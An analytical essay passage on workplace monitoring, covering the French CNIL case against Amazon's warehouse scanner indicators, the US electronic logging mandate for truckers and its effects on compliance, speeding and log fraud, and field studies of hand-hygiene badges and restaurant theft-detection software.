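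CNIL objected that workers might have to justify any interruption, even though Amazon already had plenty of other live data for managing quality and safety. It thought Amazon could have checked each worker's total idle time weekly. A weekly total would be enough to identify someone who often takes long breaks, but it would not help find a conveyor that has just jammed. The Council of State held that the indicator was proportionate. It reasoned that the indicator flagged only idle periods of more than ten consecutive minutes, no matter how often shorter pauses occurred, and did not govern legally required breaks.

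The latency indicator covered gaps of less than ten minutes. Wolters Kluwer reports that Amazon justified it by pointing out that supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of workers were at their stations. Of the three indicators, this one is the closest to simple attendance-taking, and its aim had little to do with parcels from the start.

CNIL and the court describe latency differently. CNIL's public summary defines it as an interruption of one to ten minutes and objects that Amazon could constantly monitor even very short stops. According to PPC Land, the court described the indicator as applying only immediately before and after scheduled breaks. The court held it lawful because of that narrow window. Wolters Kluwer, citing the numbered paragraphs of CNIL's decision, says the scanners recorded these gaps at "critical moments of the day", the start and end of shifts and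 breaks. CNIL's full decision therefore mentioned the limit, though its public summary left it out. A three-minute trip to the toilet would count at any time under the summary's definition, but only next to a break under the court's, where a long walk back from the canteen might also count.

CNIL and the court disagreed about all three indicators because they differed on what makes the monitoring intrusive. To flag an eleven-minute gap, software has to time every gap, and CNIL objected to that constant timing. The court focused on what triggered a flag and found the triggers narrow enough. CNIL's approach seems closer to a worker's position, since someone who steps away for four minutes can't be sure it won't become eleven. The court's approach gives employers a clear rule to follow, because a threshold and a list of tasks are easy to check. But thresholds limit only the flags. According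 to Wolters Kluwer, supervisors could also look up the time of each scan, so they could find a nine-minute gap without an indicator.

### Thirty-one days

The Council of State agreed with CNIL that Amazon had kept worker data for an unlawfully long time. Amazon stored every worker's quality and productivity indicators for 31 days, and supervisors could view them as raw data or as hourly, daily and weekly statistics. CNIL thought that live data and a selection of totals, such as weekly ones, would be enough for helping workers, moving them between tasks, planning shifts and appraising performance. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, the court objected that Amazon had kept the indicators for a variety of purposes without distinguishing between them. PPC Land reports that the court called this serious negligence, and that Amazon had failed to show why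 it needed each indicator for all 31 days.

The court cut the fine to 15 million euros. The reduced fine also covers breaches that Amazon did not contest. Amazon had failed to inform temporary workers properly about how it used their data, and it had given employees and visitors incomplete information about video surveillance. Several people had also shared one account with a weak password to access the video software.

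The ruling makes sense if finding a problem is treated separately from keeping a history. A manager who wants to fix a jam needs to know about a gap within minutes and has little use for it three weeks later, while someone building a case against a worker needs the older records. A short retention period therefore limits scope creep even if nobody has listed the forbidden uses, because a manager can't search last month's gaps for reasons to dismiss someone once the company has deleted them. It doesn't protect workers from a supervisor who acts on the same day, and weekly totals can still support a dismissal.

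During the proceedings, Amazon offered to drop the Stow Machine Gun indicator, raise the idle-time trigger from ten minutes to thirty and, according to Wolters Kluwer, cut data retention to seven days. CNIL did not count these changes in Amazon's favor because Amazon had not made them by the time of the inspection. The court has since held the indicators lawful, so the GDPR case gives Amazon no reason to keep the first two promises. Only the retention change addresses a breach that the court upheld.

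### From stock control to warning letters

The French inspection also shows that a single set of scans can serve many purposes. Amazon told CNIL that it tracked 43 quality indicators through the scanners. According to CNIL's account and Wolters Kluwer's reading of the decision, the main uses were as follows.

| Data | Use in running the warehouse | Use in judging the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned per hour | Managing orders, moving staff to busy tasks | Coaching, choosing teams, weekly appraisal; a letter if performance fell more than 10% in a week |
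| Errors | Keeping stock and orders accurate | Coaching and identifying training needs |
| Scans under 1.25 seconds apart | Finding items stored wrongly or unsafely | An error recorded against the worker |
| Gaps over ten minutes | Finding faults and bottlenecks | A letter if idle time was excessive |
| Short gaps around shifts and breaks | Checking that stations were staffed | Checking that the worker was at the station |

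Amazon called the letters "awareness letters", and their stated purpose was to discuss whether the worker needed retraining. But CNIL found that disciplinary sanctions followed such letters, and that Amazon might send a worker for retraining after a single day of underperformance. So a scan made to record a kettle's location could eventually become part of a disciplinary case.

Whether this is scope creep depends on which statement of Amazon's aims is used. In its public reply to CNIL, Amazon said that idle time shows "abnormal failure" in the supply chain and helps teams spot problems that could endanger operations or safety. It did not mention unauthorised breaks. Sending a worker a warning letter for being idle falls outside that aim. But Amazon had told CNIL about unauthorised breaks, and had named work planning, training and weekly evaluation among its purposes. Most of the uses were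 within this broader set of aims from the start.

CNIL also inspected the system at only one point in time, so its findings cannot show that managers began with stock control and later moved on to discipline. Amazon may instead have defined the system's scope so broadly that it had little room to expand. CNIL did not need to settle this because it based its case on minimisation and legal basis, not on purpose limitation, the GDPR's separate rule about reusing data for new purposes.

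### Work games

Workers respond by learning how the numbers work. In the forums that Cheon followed, they shared methods they called "tricks" for raising their rate, and asked what to do with badly stowed items. They also checked whether the system was recording them as inactive, and alerted colleagues who hadn't realised it was tracking them.

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as a work game, an idea they take from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. Burawoy worked in a factory and found that he and his workmates became absorbed in "making out", an improvised contest to beat their production quotas. Neither the extra money nor fear of the bosses seemed enough to explain how much they cared about winning. The game made dull work bearable and gave them a feeling of control, and it also got more work out of them for the company.

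Cheon and Erickson say that the scanner tricks workers described to them mostly fit management's interest in high productivity, so they doubt that Amazon will bother to stop them. They distinguish three forms of resistance: active consent-resistance, passive consent-resistance and non-consenting resistance. The first two names are meant to sound contradictory. A worker who finds a clever way to meet the required rate evades some of the system's control but accepts its target, and in that sense both resists and consents.

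This complicates the difference between gaming and resistance. When the football fan in the depot games the clock, the shop loses an hour of his work, but when a picker finds a trick that meets the rate by picking more items, the company gains. If most tricks are like the picker's, a high rate is still some evidence of output, and the measure has held up better than Goodhart's law might lead one to expect. The rate does not measure the effect on quality or on the worker's back.

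This evidence is biased, though, as Cheon and Erickson point out. They expect that workers withheld some tricks, particularly those Amazon could identify and block. The tricks they heard about are likely to be harmless, since workers had the most reason to hide any that cost Amazon money. Sixteen interviews with volunteers can't show how common those are.

### Pace and injury

If tracking makes people work faster, it may also lead to more injuries. In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published an investigation of Amazon's warehouses. The staff calculated that the warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described Project Soteria, an internal study in which an Amazon team found a link between working speed and injury and proposed easing discipline for slow work. According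 to the Senate staff, Amazon's leaders rejected the proposals.

Amazon said the investigation was factually wrong and relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It also said that another internal team had reviewed and rejected the Soteria findings, and that its injury rates had fallen substantially since 2019. The company prefers to compare itself with other very large warehouses, against which it does better. The Senate staff objected that this partly compares Amazon with itself, because Amazon makes up much of that group.

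A higher injury rate would not show that scanners were the cause, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots, their size and the goods they handle, and companies differ in how thoroughly they report injuries. A better test would compare similar workers in the same buildings with and without a required work rate. Soteria is closer to that test than a comparison of industry averages, because it looked at speed within Amazon, but the company and the Senate staff disagree about whether its analysis was sound.

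In France, Amazon defended its Stow Machine Gun indicator by arguing that workers who store items too fast may not follow safety guidelines or move with good posture. That argument was about bursts of a second or so, and does not commit Amazon to the view that 420 items an hour is dangerous. But while the indicator flagged workers who hurried a single scan, the rate gave them a reason to hurry all shift. CNIL considered the combined effect when it set the original fine. It found that the monitoring put workers under continuous pressure, and that the constraints on them contributed directly to Amazon's profits and gave it an advantage over its competitors.

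## Electronic logs of truck drivers' hours in the United States

The US government requires electronic logging devices (ELDs) in trucks to prevent crashes by tired drivers, an aim few people dispute. Unlike Amazon's scanners, which flag people for doing too little work, ELDs flag drivers for working too much.

Federal rules have limited interstate truckers' hours since 1937. Levinson notes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that, ever since then, truckers, their employers and their customers have circumvented the rules when money was at stake. Today a driver carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours, and only within 14 hours of starting work. Both limits reset after ten hours off duty. The 14-hour window generally keeps running while the driver eats, refuels or waits for a warehouse to load the trailer.

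Hours are a proxy for fatigue, which is only one cause of crashes. A driver kept awake by a crying baby during ten hours off duty may be dangerous in the second hour of driving, yet have a clean log. The log will also show a violation if a driver who is still wide awake drives for 11 hours and five minutes. But hours are easy to count, and a roadside inspector has no good way to measure tiredness.

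For decades, drivers recorded their hours on paper by drawing a line across a printed grid with rows for driving, other work, rest in the truck's bunk and time off. Truckers called the logs comic books because they were easy to falsify. A driver who needed two more hours could draw the driving line two hours shorter, or keep a second logbook for inspectors.

In 2012 Congress ordered a switch to electronic logging devices (ELDs), and from 18 December 2017 nearly all long-distance trucks had to carry one. An ELD connects to the engine and automatically records the driver as driving once the truck reaches about 5 mph. It cannot detect whether the driver of a parked truck is asleep, doing paperwork or helping to unload, so the driver still enters those activities by hand. Even if it works perfectly, an ELD therefore stops drivers from logging driving time as rest, but not from logging other work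 as rest.

The Department of Transportation forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. In the department's cost-benefit analysis, though, savings on paperwork were worth more than the gains in safety.

### What changed after December 2017

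Many large carriers had installed devices years before the mandate, so it changed little for them. Small firms and owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, were more likely to have waited until devices were required. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, used this difference to estimate the mandate's effects. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. If violations fell by five points among small carriers and one point among large ones, the estimated effect of the mandate would be a four-point drop.

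The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. Eight large carriers served as the comparison group. Inspectors were lenient with drivers who lacked a device until the end of March 2018, then imposed heavier penalties on them.

The researchers had circulated a first draft in January 2019, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* Supply Chain Dive reported its overall figures for violations of the hours rules, and Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* its crash counts. The researchers gave separate figures for owner-operators in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

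| Measure | Before the mandate | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an hours violation, all carriers | 6% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation, owner-operators | 10.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Average crashes per week | 1,717 | 1,912 | 1,703 |

Compliance improved greatly. The crash counts in the last row are harder to interpret because light enforcement ran from mid-December to March, when road conditions are worst. Comparing the first eight months of 2018 with the same months of 2017 avoids this problem. In their article for MH&L News, the researchers reported that weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among owner-operators and by roughly as much among carriers with two to six trucks. Crashes among large carriers fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

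Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. These violations rose from 248 a week to 356 among owner-operators, an increase of about 43%. The increase was 18.6% for carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5% for large carriers.

The published paper is more cautious than the draft. According to the University of Arkansas, it estimates that single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate and 26% more unsafe-driving violations. The draft put the increase in unsafe-driving violations at 43%, presumably because it compared two years and so included whatever else changed between them. The published paper concludes only that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have risen. The University of Arkansas made a much stronger claim in the title of its press release, *Trucking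 Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*.

### Did the devices cause it?

The electronic logging mandate almost certainly caused most of the fall in recorded hours violations. Violations fell in two steps that matched the two stages of enforcement, and they fell most among owner-operators and small firms, which had to change the most. Some of the remaining violations may have become harder to find.

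The rise in unsafe driving is less certain, because 2018 was a boom year for American trucking. High freight prices made every extra mile worth more and drew new firms into the business, most of them small. Scott and his colleagues controlled for freight volume and the number of registered carriers and inspections. Those controls should account for the extra trucks on the road, but not for drivers hurrying more.

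Eight large carriers are also an odd comparison group for drivers who own a single truck. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) cites substantial evidence that larger carriers comply better with safety rules, although they lose drivers faster. Many also cap their trucks' speed electronically, so their drivers had little room to speed up in response to the boom. Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the mandate, even if they differed to begin with. That assumption would fail if the boom led only drivers without speed caps to drive faster.

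The study's finding that crashes did not fall is stronger evidence against a large safety benefit than against the modest one the government had forecast. At 1,717 crashes a week, carriers had about 89,000 a year, so the forecast of 1,844 fewer was a reduction of only about 2%. Weather or a busy freight season could easily hide an effect that small, especially in data that end five months after strict enforcement began.

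Earlier research was more favourable to the devices. A 2014 Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study for the federal regulator found that trucks with electronic recorders had a crash rate about 12% lower than trucks without them. But the carriers using recorders had chosen to install them and may have been more careful in other ways, and the data included too few fatigue-related crashes to test whether the recorders reduced them. The government has been unable to confirm that the mandate improved safety, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

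A better test might compare small carriers with each other. Trucks with engines from before 2000 are exempt from the mandate, and some owner-operators still run them. If drivers of newer trucks started speeding in 2018 and drivers of exempt trucks didn't, the freight boom would be a poor explanation. People who keep a twenty-year-old truck may differ from other drivers, but they run the same kind of business in the same freight market.

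On present evidence, the mandate made drivers obey the limits on their hours and probably made some hurry, but nobody has shown that it prevented crashes.

### The same miles in fewer hours

Suppose a driver has to deliver a load 605 miles away within a 14-hour working day. With all 11 permitted driving hours available, the driver needs to average 55 mph. If the warehouse takes four hours to load the trailer, only ten hours remain, and the required average rises to 60.5 mph. A truck at that speed carries 21% more energy into a collision than one at 55 mph, because energy grows with the square of speed. If the wait came at the start of the day, the half-hour break required after eight hours of driving raises the average to nearly 64 mph.

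With a paper log, the driver could have recorded a start time four hours later than the real one and driven at 55 mph. That would have been illegal, and the driver would have been on the road after being awake for 15 hours or more. The electronic logging device (ELD) prevents this, but it doesn't address delays at the warehouse or the customer's deadline.

Carriers pay most drivers by the mile or load, and often pay little or nothing for waiting, which adds to the pressure. "Speeding tickets went up for the smaller guys," Scott told FreightWaves in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. He thought the increase made sense given the evidence that the mandate had reduced their productivity. In January 2018, the Department of Transportation's inspector general had estimated that each additional 15 minutes in the average wait at a warehouse raised the expected crash rate by 6.2%.

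Two economists, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, described the general problem in 1991. In a simple version of their multitask model, a worker puts effort *x* into a task that the employer measures and effort *y* into one that it doesn't. Each unit of *x* earns a reward *b*, or avoids a penalty of that size. Nobody rewards *y*, but the worker cares about it anyway, and values each unit at *m*. The total cost of the effort to the worker is

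½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*

where *k* lies between 0 and 1. The last term makes the two tasks compete, since more effort on one raises the cost of an extra unit of the other. The worker increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings, which means that *b* = *x* + *ky* and *m* = *y* + *kx*. Solving the two equations gives

*x* = (*b* − *km*) / (1 − *k*²)

*y* = (*m* − *kb*) / (1 − *k*²)

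A larger *b* raises *x* and lowers *y*. With *k* at one half and *m* at 1, the numbers come out as follows.

| Incentive on the measured task (*b*) | Measured effort (*x*) | Unmeasured effort (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The worker in the bottom row cares about the unmeasured task as much as the worker in the top row, but no longer has the capacity to do it. For a truck driver, *x* is keeping to legal hours and *y* is driving carefully. The ELD raised *b* by making violations of the hours rules harder to hide. Keeping to legal hours and driving carefully both slow the delivery, so under a fixed deadline, a driver who does more of one has less time for the other.

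In this model, a stronger incentive can still do good on balance. If the public values a unit of *x* at *v* and a unit of *y* at *w*, raising *b* helps as long as *v* is greater than *kw*. With *k* at one half, stricter logging would backfire only if careful driving mattered more than twice as much as legal hours. It may well matter that much. According to the University of Arkansas summary, research has found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one for unsafe driving. Nobody has measured *k*, though, and it could even be negative for some drivers, because those who are better rested thanks to the device may find it easier to drive carefully.

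One remedy is to measure the second task as well. Regulators had proposed making heavy trucks carry speed limiters, which would have closed off the easiest way to make up lost time. When the 2019 draft appeared, the research foundation of the owner-operators' association warned that safety advocates might use it to argue for just that, as Land Line reported. The government has since withdrawn the proposal. FMCSA's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) argues that limiters created a hazard by forcing trucks to go slower than the traffic around them. (FMCSA is the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the agency in charge of the hours rules and the devices.)

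Another remedy is to make the two tasks compete less. Scott and his colleagues suggested more flexible hours rules, since large carriers can leave a trailer at a customer's warehouse and collect it later, while a small carrier's driver has to wait. In September 2025 FMCSA proposed a pilot programme in which drivers could pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours. The driver in the example would then have 13 hours left after loading, enough for all 11 hours of driving at 55 mph. But the workday would stretch to 17 hours, which could bring back the fatigue that the 14-hour limit was meant to prevent. Paying drivers for the time they spend waiting would reduce the pressure to speed without lengthening the day. It would also give warehouses a reason to load faster if carriers passed the cost on to them.

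### Coins, lateness and distrust

The truck study had to infer what drivers would have done without the mandate. An experiment can instead assign monitoring at random, as Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder did in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016). They hired students to identify euro coins and varied whether they checked the work and how severely they penalised mistakes. They also recorded whether the students handed the work in on time and whether they stole any of the coins, neither of which carried a reward or penalty.

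Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh. Punctuality got substantially worse under monitoring whether the penalties were harsh or mild. Theft did not change, and about a tenth of the students stole coins either way.

The result for mild penalties is hard to explain with the multitask model. If students were late because they were putting more effort into accuracy, their work should have been better, but it wasn't. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating against an employer that had shown it didn't trust them.

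Many truckers also felt distrusted. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, the sociologist Karen Levy says drivers took the devices to mean "We don't trust you to tell the truth," which they found hard to accept. Many told her that the industry's real problems were waiting time, low pay and conditions that make people quit.

Still, lost time probably explains more of the speeding than resentment does. A driver who speeds to spite the government risks a ticket, a crash and his own truck, while a student who hands in some coins late risks very little. Speeding also helps a driver recover lost income. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that monitoring one kind of conduct can worsen another even when nobody is short of time, so paying drivers for the time they spend waiting might not eliminate all of the added speeding.

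### From legal hours to fleet management

Levy, who teaches at Cornell University, began studying truckers in 2011. She interviewed drivers, managers and officials over several years and published the results in *Data Driven* (2022). When she started, electronic logs were not yet mandatory, but some carriers already used them. She found that the logs usually came with other tools.

LPE Project's *Labor under many eyes* compares the electronic log requirement to a law requiring everyone to own a phone that can make calls. Nearly every phone on sale also has a camera, satellite positioning and an internet connection, so in practice the law would require everyone to carry those too. Vendors likewise sell the required log as part of a package that can report a truck's location, fuel use, speed and hard braking to the carrier. Once a carrier has had to buy the device, the additional monitoring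 costs little, and some carriers have since added cameras that use AI to watch the driver.

The log exists to stop people from driving too much, but it also shows a dispatcher exactly how much longer each driver may legally drive. A driver who pulls over with two hours left because of ice or sleepiness now has to explain why she isn't using them. The legal maximum starts to work as a target, a form of scope creep that nearly reverses the purpose of the hours rule. *Utilization of the American Truck Driver* (2020), a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied machine learning to six months of raw logs to find opportunities for management to "control and improve driver utilization".

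That need not be bad for drivers. They can use the logs to prove how long a warehouse kept a truck waiting, when previously they could only complain about it. Whether the logs help or harm drivers depends largely on who may see the data and for what purpose.

Levy's 2015 article *The Contexts of Control* described how the flow of data changed the relationship between drivers and dispatchers. A driver on the road used to know more than anyone in the office about the weather, the traffic and his own condition. Live data let dispatchers challenge his account of all three. Companies also used performance data to compare drivers with their colleagues, and enlisted drivers' families to help improve the drivers' scores.

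The law limits the government's use of logs much more tightly than the employer's. Officials may use ELD data only to enforce safety rules. Carriers may not use the data to harass drivers, but the regulation defines harassment narrowly, as conduct that a carrier knows or should know will make a driver exceed the hours limits or drive while ill or tired. A dispatcher who uses the log to press a rested driver to work every legal minute does not break this rule. FMCSA added the ban on harassment after a federal appeals court threw out an earlier device rule in 2011 because the agency had neglected the problem.

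Some drivers resisted openly through the owner-operators' association, which challenged the final rule in court and lost in 2016. Other drivers damaged the equipment, left the industry or looked for trucks with engines old enough to be exempt. FMCSA confirmed in 2026 that it would keep that exemption.

Inspectors knew paper logs well, but the electronic devices came in many makes with different screens, and Levy found that some inspectors were uncomfortable asking the driver for help. An officer in a hurry might accept a sticker announcing an electronic log as a proxy for the log, itself only a proxy for rest, and wave the truck on. Some drivers noticed and put the sticker on trucks that had no device, which Levy calls decoy compliance.

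### Faked logs

An electronic log is much harder to falsify than a paper one if the driver acts alone and the device records accurately. The mandate was based on the assumption that this would hold generally. But FMCSA let manufacturers certify their own products, and some found customers who wanted devices that allowed false logs.

Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports the agency's allegations that some providers ran support lines carriers could call to erase driving time and insert rest periods while the truck was still moving, and that others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. The agency also said some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, which made the driving time look shorter. At that speed, the 605-mile trip would be logged as about four hours and 40 minutes of driving, leaving more than six hours of legal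 driving time.

Companies can also falsify logs on a working device by inventing drivers. In December 2022, a truck operated by Triton Logistics killed three people on a highway near Williamsburg, Virginia. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* links the crash to a "ghost driver" scheme, in which a carrier assigns some of a driver's hours to someone who isn't in the truck. Federal crash investigators later urged FMCSA to tighten its device requirements to guard against fake logs.

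FMCSA announced a new vetting process in December 2025. Before listing a device, staff would check the provider's contact details, the device's technical specifications and pictures of it, and compare the application with devices the agency had already revoked, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers' ELDs*. The comparison matters because revoked devices had been coming back under new registrations, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. The agency still did not require testing by an independent laboratory.

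The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) counted 42 devices removed through the new vetting by February. On 12 November 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off its list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121 of them, and providers withdrew the other 12.

Penalties for drivers increased as well. Since 1 April 2026, an inspector who finds a false log that results from tampering must take the driver off the road, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026). The driver loses the income from that trip, even if the carrier phoned the support line. Drivers at honest carriers can also lose work if their logging device is revoked. Carriers have 60 days to replace it, after which inspectors may stop their drivers from working, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list*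 (2026). FMCSA reinstated one of the removed devices, Forza, about a week later, when a cautious carrier might already have paid for a replacement.

Tampering does seem to be a sign of a dangerous carrier. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and officials, studied a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026 together with two years of crash records. Carriers cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers, according to Lockridge's *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (2026).

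The alliance warned that this was only an association, and its own data support that warning. Inspectors also ordered more of these carriers' vehicles off the road. Faking logs doesn't cause mechanical faults such as worn brakes, so these firms probably neglect safety in several ways. Tampering may therefore be useful for deciding which carriers to inspect, even though the study cannot show how many crashes accurate logs would prevent. The campaign's dates were also announced in advance, which gave the worst offenders a chance to keep their trucks parked.

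The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, now wants independent certification, better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers, as Lockridge reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (2026). A laboratory test would catch a badly made device, but a provider could pass with a compliant one and start helping drivers falsify logs through its support line the following week. Detecting that fraud requires regularly comparing the logs with evidence the provider doesn't control, such as fuel receipts, toll records and the time the warehouse signed for the load.

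## Field studies of monitoring in hospitals, restaurants and a phone factory

Truck drivers obeyed their logging devices without becoming measurably safer, but monitoring had better results in hospitals and restaurants. Hospital staff cleaned their hands more often once badges recorded it, although the improvement later faded. Restaurant servers stole less once software reported suspicious bills to their managers. In a Chinese phone factory, however, workers produced more after a curtain hid them from view.

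### Badges that record hand washing

Few nurses would dispute the rule that they clean their hands before touching a patient, but hospital staff often follow it less than half the time, partly because it applies so often. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* cites an official estimate that a nurse may need to wash up to 100 times in a 12-hour shift, which would take 50 minutes at half a minute per wash.

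In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) examined whether electronic badges could improve compliance, using data on more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals between February 2010 and August 2013. The same team had found earlier that compliance fell from 43% at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35% by the end, which looks more like tiredness than disagreement with the rule.

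Each caregiver wore a radio badge, which readers detected when the caregiver entered a patient's room or used a soap or sanitiser dispenser. Managers received figures for each person and each unit, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). ECRI's *Evaluation* (2018), a review of the same product, defines the compliance rate as the number of times people cleaned their hands divided by the number of times they should have.

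This proxy errs in both directions. The system may record a missed wash when a nurse steps in to ask what a patient wants for lunch, and it records a success when a nurse rubs her hands for one second before inserting a catheter. But the proxy is hard to fake, because anyone who sets off a dispenser ends up with soap or sanitiser on their hands. *Sensor-Based Monitoring of Hand Hygiene in Hospitals* (Hostettler et al.) describes a looser design that counts five seconds of standing at a dispenser as washing, so a nurse could satisfy it without cleaning her hands.

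After the badges were activated, dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day, an increase of 62%. Workers without badges did not change their habits, so a general hygiene campaign is an unlikely explanation. Use kept rising until about the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above the level before the badges. The researchers calculated that at this rate of decline the gain would take ten years to disappear, although their data covered only three and a half.

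Results varied a lot between units. RFID Journal reports that 55 of the 71 units improved, which leaves 16 that didn't. Staats and colleagues also found that units with better compliance before the badges gained more from them, even though the worst units had the most room to improve. Perhaps the good units already had managers who cared about the figures. *Hospital goes high tech, improves hand hygiene* gives an example from an Alabama hospital with a similar system, where the surgical intensive care unit reached 100% compliance under a nurse manager who told staff, "If you are going to work here, do hand hygiene."

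Without badges, hospitals usually have a colleague observe handwashing, and the observer's presence affects the result. One hospital reported in American Nurse (2015) that its human observers typically recorded compliance above 90% among nurses, while sensors recorded 50%. The sensors counted every entry to and exit from a room, so the two methods may not have measured the same thing. Still, a gap of 40 points suggests that many nurses washed their hands because someone was watching. After the hospital introduced the system, compliance measured by the sensors rose above 80%.

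Levin, Razon and colleagues, in *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system*, describe an intensive care unit where a system of personal bracelets failed and the hospital removed it. Staats and his colleagues got their data from the badges' manufacturer, Proventix, and never visited the hospitals, so they could not tell which managers discussed the figures with their staff or whether anyone faced discipline over them.

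### When the badges came off

Twelve units at nine of the hospitals stopped using the badges, typically after about a year, when the budget ran out. Some kept counting how often people used the dispensers, so the researchers still had data. According to RFID Journal, compliance in these units was about 46% before the badges and 55% with them, then fell to 44% after they were gone. UCLA Anderson Review reports that dispenser use fell 19% below its starting level, from 35 times a day before the study to 28.4 afterwards. The two measures may not move together because dispenser use per bed also depends on how many beds are full.

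An employer who removes a system may therefore be worse off than one who never installed it. Suppose a unit's hand-washing rate rises from 46% to 55% during a year with badges, then falls to 44% when they are removed and stays there. The unit gains nine percentage points for one year and loses two in every later year. After four and a half years without the badges, the losses have cancelled the gain, and the hospital has also paid for the equipment. On these figures, a pilot scheme to find out whether monitoring works can leave people's habits worse after it ends.

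The researchers suggest that habits got worse, even after a year of extra washing, because the badges had crowded out caregivers' own motives. On this account, a nurse who used to wash for the patient's sake began to wash for the record, and the old motive did not immediately return when the recording stopped. Another possibility is that staff took the removal of the badges as a sign that management had stopped caring. The two explanations call for different remedies. A manager could counter the second by announcing another way of promoting hygiene on the day the badges are removed, but it is less clear how to restore a motive that monitoring has displaced.

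Twelve units are a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. A hospital that could no longer afford badges might also have been short of nurses, and rushed nurses wash their hands less often. The drop below the starting level is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

In a smaller study, researchers installed a monitoring system in a Toronto rehabilitation unit for three four-week rounds, six months apart. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene*, published by Becker's ASC, reports that dispenser use rose when the system was in place, declined as monitoring continued, and recovered when a new round began. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a hospital might get more from occasional rounds than from a permanent system that staff have learned to ignore.

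### Software that reports theft by servers

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied Restaurant Guard, a program that looked for six related scams by restaurant servers and sent managers a weekly report naming suspects. One scam is cancelling a sale after the customer has paid. Another is known in the trade as the wagon wheel. For example, after a customer pays cash for a meal and a $3 lemonade and leaves, the server moves the lemonade in the billing system to another table that has just ordered one, reprints the first bill without it and pockets the $3.

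The software company NCR designed the program to miss some thefts rather than risk accusing an honest server, so it flagged only large and blatant patterns. Unlike the manager of the returns depot, a restaurant manager shares the harm from a false flag. A wrongly accused server may become resentful or quit, and training a replacement takes time and money. The flagged losses averaged $108 per restaurant per week, which the researchers describe as a small part of the total.

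The study covered 392 restaurants in five American chains between March 2010 and February 2012. NCR's team installed the program in one restaurant after another according to its own travel schedule, so the restaurants still waiting could serve as a comparison group. The company also ran the program on old sales records, so the researchers could learn about earlier thefts that the managers never saw.

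| Weekly figures per restaurant | Average | Estimated effect of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged theft | $108 | Down about $24 (22%) |
| Total revenue | $43,697 | Up $2,975 (7%) |
| Drinks revenue | $8,879 | Up $927 (10.5%) |
| Tips as a share of the bill | 14.8% | Up 0.3 percentage points |

The rise in revenue was more than 120 times the fall in flagged theft. Either the software stopped a great deal of theft that it never flagged, or servers began to sell more. Pierce and colleagues favour the second explanation, though they can't rule out the first. American servers earn most of their income from tips, so those who can no longer steal can make up the money by selling more drinks and giving better service. Unlike the truckers who sped up, these servers shifted their effort to something the employer wanted. The gain might be much smaller in a country where servers don't depend on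 tips.

The researchers estimated the effect in two ways to check whether theft had fallen only because managers replaced the thieves. They first compared all the servers at each restaurant before and after the installation, then tracked only the individual servers who worked there in both periods. If honest newcomers had caused the drop, it would have appeared only in the first comparison, but theft fell by five to six cents per server per hour in both.

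Of the 22,150 servers in the data, 4,034 had at least one flagged theft before their restaurants adopted the program, and firing nearly a fifth of the staff would have been expensive. Most managers the researchers interviewed preferred to mention the new software in conversation or announce it to everybody. Servers with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but they were not especially likely to do so in the two weeks after a flag. They probably left by choice, perhaps for restaurants without the program.

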